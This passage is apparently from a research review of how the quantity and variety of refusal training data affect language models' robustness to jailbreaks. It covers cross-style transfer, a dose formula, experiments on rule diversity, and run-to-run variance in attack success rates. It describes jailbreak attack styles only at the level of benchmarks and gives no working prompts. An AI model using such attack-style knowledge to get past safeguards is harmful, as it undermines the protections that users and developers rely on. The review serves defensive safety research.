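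Wider coverage is a harder explanation to support when models improve on topics, attack styles or languages absent from training. Egida's models improved on topics and attack styles missing from their DPO training, and training on English refusals protected models in other languages. Guan and colleagues also trained models on a single harm domain (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity) and tested them on the others and on a general safety set. DPO transferred better across domains than any of the steering methods, especially from a single domain to general safety. These results are averages over three models with three training runs each, so they are less likely than most to be due to chance. However, all three models had earlier safety training, which probably covered the "unseen" domains.

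Sreedhar and colleagues' guard model got most of the benefit of 5,000 different examples from repeated passes through 500. Repeating examples adds no coverage, so coverage can't explain the improvement from repeating them, however we define kinds of examples.

A small extension of the model can represent transfer. Let *nᵢ* be the number of training examples of kind *i*, and let *s*, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of an example's effect that carries over to other kinds. The effective dose against kind *i* is then:

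dose = *nᵢ* + *s* (*n* − *nᵢ*)

If *s* is 0, only examples of the same kind help, and if *s* is 1, only the total number matters. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and a developer has 1,200 examples. The table shows the dose when all are in one attack style and when they are spread evenly over 12.

| Attack in the test | 1 style in training | 12 styles in training |
|---|---|---|
| The style in the narrow set | 1,200 | 210 |
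| One of the other 11 styles | 120 | 210 |
| A style in neither set | 120 | 120 |

The dose against a style in neither set depends only on the total number of examples. Variety nearly doubles the dose against the 11 styles that only the broad set includes. The Egida and TRIDENT experiments roughly fit this pattern. Egida tested mostly unseen kinds and found that volume mattered more than variety, while the clearest gain in TRIDENT came from a style that only the varied set contained. The formula is only a sketch. It treats *s* as a constant, but experiments on simpler tasks suggest that *s* can depend on the number of kinds.

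### When variety creates generalization

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, trained small language models from scratch to follow string-replacement rules. For example, given the rule "aa becomes bac" and the string "caaba", the correct output is "cbacba". Every training set had one million examples, but the number of different rules varied. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

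Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, but models trained on more than 1,000 rules did so reliably, even with few examples of each. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, places the sharp transition at around 400 rules. In the formula above, *s* is near 0 with a few hundred rules and near 1 with a thousand. Memorizing each rule is apparently enough until the number of rules passes the threshold, after which learning the general procedure works better.

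The threshold complicates the coverage model because it lets wider coverage help with kinds that are still missing from the training set. A dose-response curve can also drop suddenly when random sampling brings in enough different kinds.

When Zhang and colleagues gave some rules far more examples than others, models trained on 10,000 or more rules still generalized. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once the imbalance was large enough, which the researchers attribute to the rare rules contributing too little. This fits a coverage model in which each kind needs several examples.

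Having many rules wasn't enough if they were all alike. In another experiment, the rules followed a restricted pattern, such as repeating each character several times. Models trained on one heavily restricted pattern failed on less restricted rules. Mixing three patterns helped, but models trained on 500 or fewer rules still failed. A safety dataset with thousands of variations on one kind of role play could have the same problem.

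These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. Every string rule requires a different output, whereas a refusal can be the same whatever the request, so refusal could generalize from far fewer kinds of request. The models also started with no knowledge, while a chat model has learned much about harm from pretraining. However, Zhang and colleagues found the same trend when they trained a pretrained model, Mistral 7B, to apply algebraic identities. Every training set had 50,000 examples, and the sets that covered more identities gave better results on new ones.

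The string experiments are still a reason to be cautious about negative results. Egida compared 1 attack style with 12. If models generalized to new jailbreaks only after training on several hundred styles, both numbers would be too small, and the comparison would show no benefit from variety.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate quantity from coverage, an experiment would need to meet several conditions at once:

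- **Number and kinds.** The training sets should combine, for example, 500, 2,000 or 8,000 examples with 4, 16 or 64 attack styles. The researchers should draw the styles at random more than once, because the result may depend on which four they happen to use.
- **Amount of training.** Every model should get the same number of updates, with smaller sets repeated as needed. Since repetition can have its own effect, a second series should fix the number of passes instead.
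- **Other data.** The amount of general data should stay the same. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* found that models became less safe whenever general preference pairs replaced part of the safety data.
- **Difficulty.** The same underlying requests should appear in every style, and every prompt should pass the same filter, such as having fooled the model before training.
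- **Answers.** The same model should write all the answers in the same format.
- **Tests.** The test should include styles from the training set, styles missing from it, and harmless lookalikes to catch over-refusal.
- **Repeats.** The researchers should train each combination several times, on more than one base model.

The competing views predict different results. If only quantity matters, the curves for 4, 16 and 64 styles will coincide. If a single example of each style is enough, each curve will be flat, and the curves for more styles will be lower on a test that includes all the styles. If each style needs several examples, every curve will fall and then flatten, and the curve for 64 styles will flatten at about 16 times as many examples as the curve for 4. If variety teaches a general skill, models trained on more styles will also do better on styles missing from their training.

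The table checks six studies against the main conditions.

| Study | What varied | Same number of updates at all sizes | Difficulty matched | Answers matched | Unseen kinds tested | Runs repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (TRIDENT) | Kinds | One size only | Not for attack styles | Probably | Partly | None reported |
| *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Egida) | Number and kinds | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | None reported |
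| Guan and colleagues | Number; harm domain separately | No | Same pool | Same pool | Yes | For 100 and 200 pairs and for harm domains |
| Li and colleagues | Number and selection | No | No | Within each dataset | Partly | None reported |
| Kang and colleagues | Number and selection | Unclear | No | Yes | Partly | None reported |
| Chang and colleagues | Source of the safety data | One size only | No | No | Partly | Yes |

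No study meets every condition. Egida comes closest in its data, since it held difficulty and answers steady while changing both the number and variety of examples, but it is unclear whether its subsets matched in size. Sharma and colleagues changed the amount of data and the number of transformations separately, which is the right basic design, but they trained classifiers rather than chat models. The most common gap is a lack of repeated runs, and Chang and colleagues show how much that can matter.

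### How much identical training varies

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues measured how much jailbreak vulnerability differs between models that should be equivalent. They started with 1-billion-parameter base models that another team had pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three models per mixture. They safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Then they sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They defined a model's vulnerability as the average share of its answers that were not refusals.

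Models' average vulnerability varied across pretraining mixtures with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Repeating pretraining on the same mixture gave a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and reordering the safety training gave 2.1. Sampling noise in the answers added only 0.15 points. Comparing two mixtures using one model of each would rank them in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23% of the time, and 15% of the time when those averages differed by at least 2 points.

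The runs also differed in which prompts succeeded. The researchers correlated the models' vulnerabilities prompt by prompt, correcting for sampling noise. Reordering the safety training left the correlation close to 1, but two models from different pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of only 0.811. Using the same random seed for pretraining raised the correlation only slightly. Two repeats of one run, with the same starting weights and data order, produced models whose correlations with each other and with the original averaged 0.844.

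### When the safety data change

Chang and colleagues then changed the safety data and compared the results over repeated runs. The original supervised fine-tuning mixture had 866,138 examples, including 110,800 safety examples from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. They replaced the safety examples with 110,800 from five other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts and the rest of the training the same.

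Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts succeeded than a new pretraining run did. The correlation in prompt success was only 0.558 between models with the same pretraining run but different safety data, compared with 0.811 between models with the same safety data but different pretraining runs. All the models had the same number of safety examples, so that number doesn't determine a model's weak points.

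The effect varied between test sets, however. On prompts from WildJailbreak's test set, the correlation between models from the same run with different safety data was 0.390. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks it was 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for models from different runs with the same safety data, so the run mattered more than the safety data on those prompts. The original safety data included nearly 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Removing them mainly affected the attacks that most resembled them, as the coverage view would predict.

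But with the main pretraining mixture, models trained on the replacement data were much less vulnerable on average (25% against 49%), although the researchers had expected them to be more vulnerable. If coverage of the tested attacks were decisive, removing WildJailbreak should have increased vulnerability.

Part of this drop may come from the judge, which often mislabeled refusals as compliance. Human checks found that only 53% of its non-refusal labels were correct under the original data, compared with 76% under the replacement data. Applying these shares would reduce the two figures to roughly 26% and 19%, a gap of 7 points instead of 24. The checks were small, so the true gap is uncertain.

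Other differences between the datasets could explain the rest. WildJailbreak pairs harmless disguised prompts with helpful answers, and removing those examples may make a model more likely to refuse any disguised prompt. The original data also included 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts, while the replacement had none. Chang and colleagues didn't set out to compare a varied dataset with a narrow one, and they tested only one replacement. The experiment shows that the content of the safety data matters a great deal at a fixed size, but it doesn't show which aspect of the content matters.

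### What this means for single-run ablations

An ablation typically trains one model on each version of a dataset, starting from the same base model, and compares the results. Pretraining then can't cause a difference between the two models, but the order of the safety examples still can. If order alone gives each result a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 2.1 × √2 ≈ 3 points. Two equally good datasets would then differ by about 6 points or more in about 1 of every 20 comparisons. If the models came from different pretraining runs, differences of about 9.5 points or more would be equally common.

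These figures come from small models that often failed. A model with an ASR of 5% can't vary as much in absolute terms, and larger models may be more stable. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, while most ablations also draw a random sample from a larger pool and test on a few hundred prompts, which both add more noise.

By this standard, TRIDENT's largest gain from mixed attack styles (27 points) is more than chance would likely produce, but the mixed set's leads of 5 and 6 points on attack collections from other sources are about as large as chance could produce. Kang and colleagues' selected jailbreaks never beat random ones by more than 1.9 points. Egida's finding that variety made no significant difference is just as uncertain, since noise of this size could easily hide a real benefit of 3 or 4 points.

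Another problem with comparing datasets on one shared base model is that the result may hold only for that model. Wu and colleagues compared TRIDENT-EDGE with WildJailbreak on three base models. On AdvBench, TRIDENT-EDGE led by 5 points with Llama 3.1 8B, 9 with Mistral 7B and 40 with Gemma 7B. On StrongREJECT, it trailed by 2 points with Llama but led by 7 with Mistral and 31 with Gemma. If they had tested only Llama, the two datasets would have seemed about equal, despite TRIDENT-EDGE's large lead with Gemma.

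More runs would help with both problems. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, nine runs on each dataset would reduce the standard error of the difference between their averages to about 1 point. Spreading the runs over several base models gives a better estimate of how a dataset performs in general. In Chang and colleagues' estimates, two base models with one safety-training run each gave a smaller standard error than one base model with four runs (2.4 points against 2.9), although the intervals overlapped.

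Training takes little computing time. The Egida team ran DPO 270 times in about 45 hours, enough runs to train all nine combinations of size and variety described above 30 times each. Its 1,048 safety evaluations took more than 1,000 hours, so testing the models would take most of the time in a well-repeated experiment.
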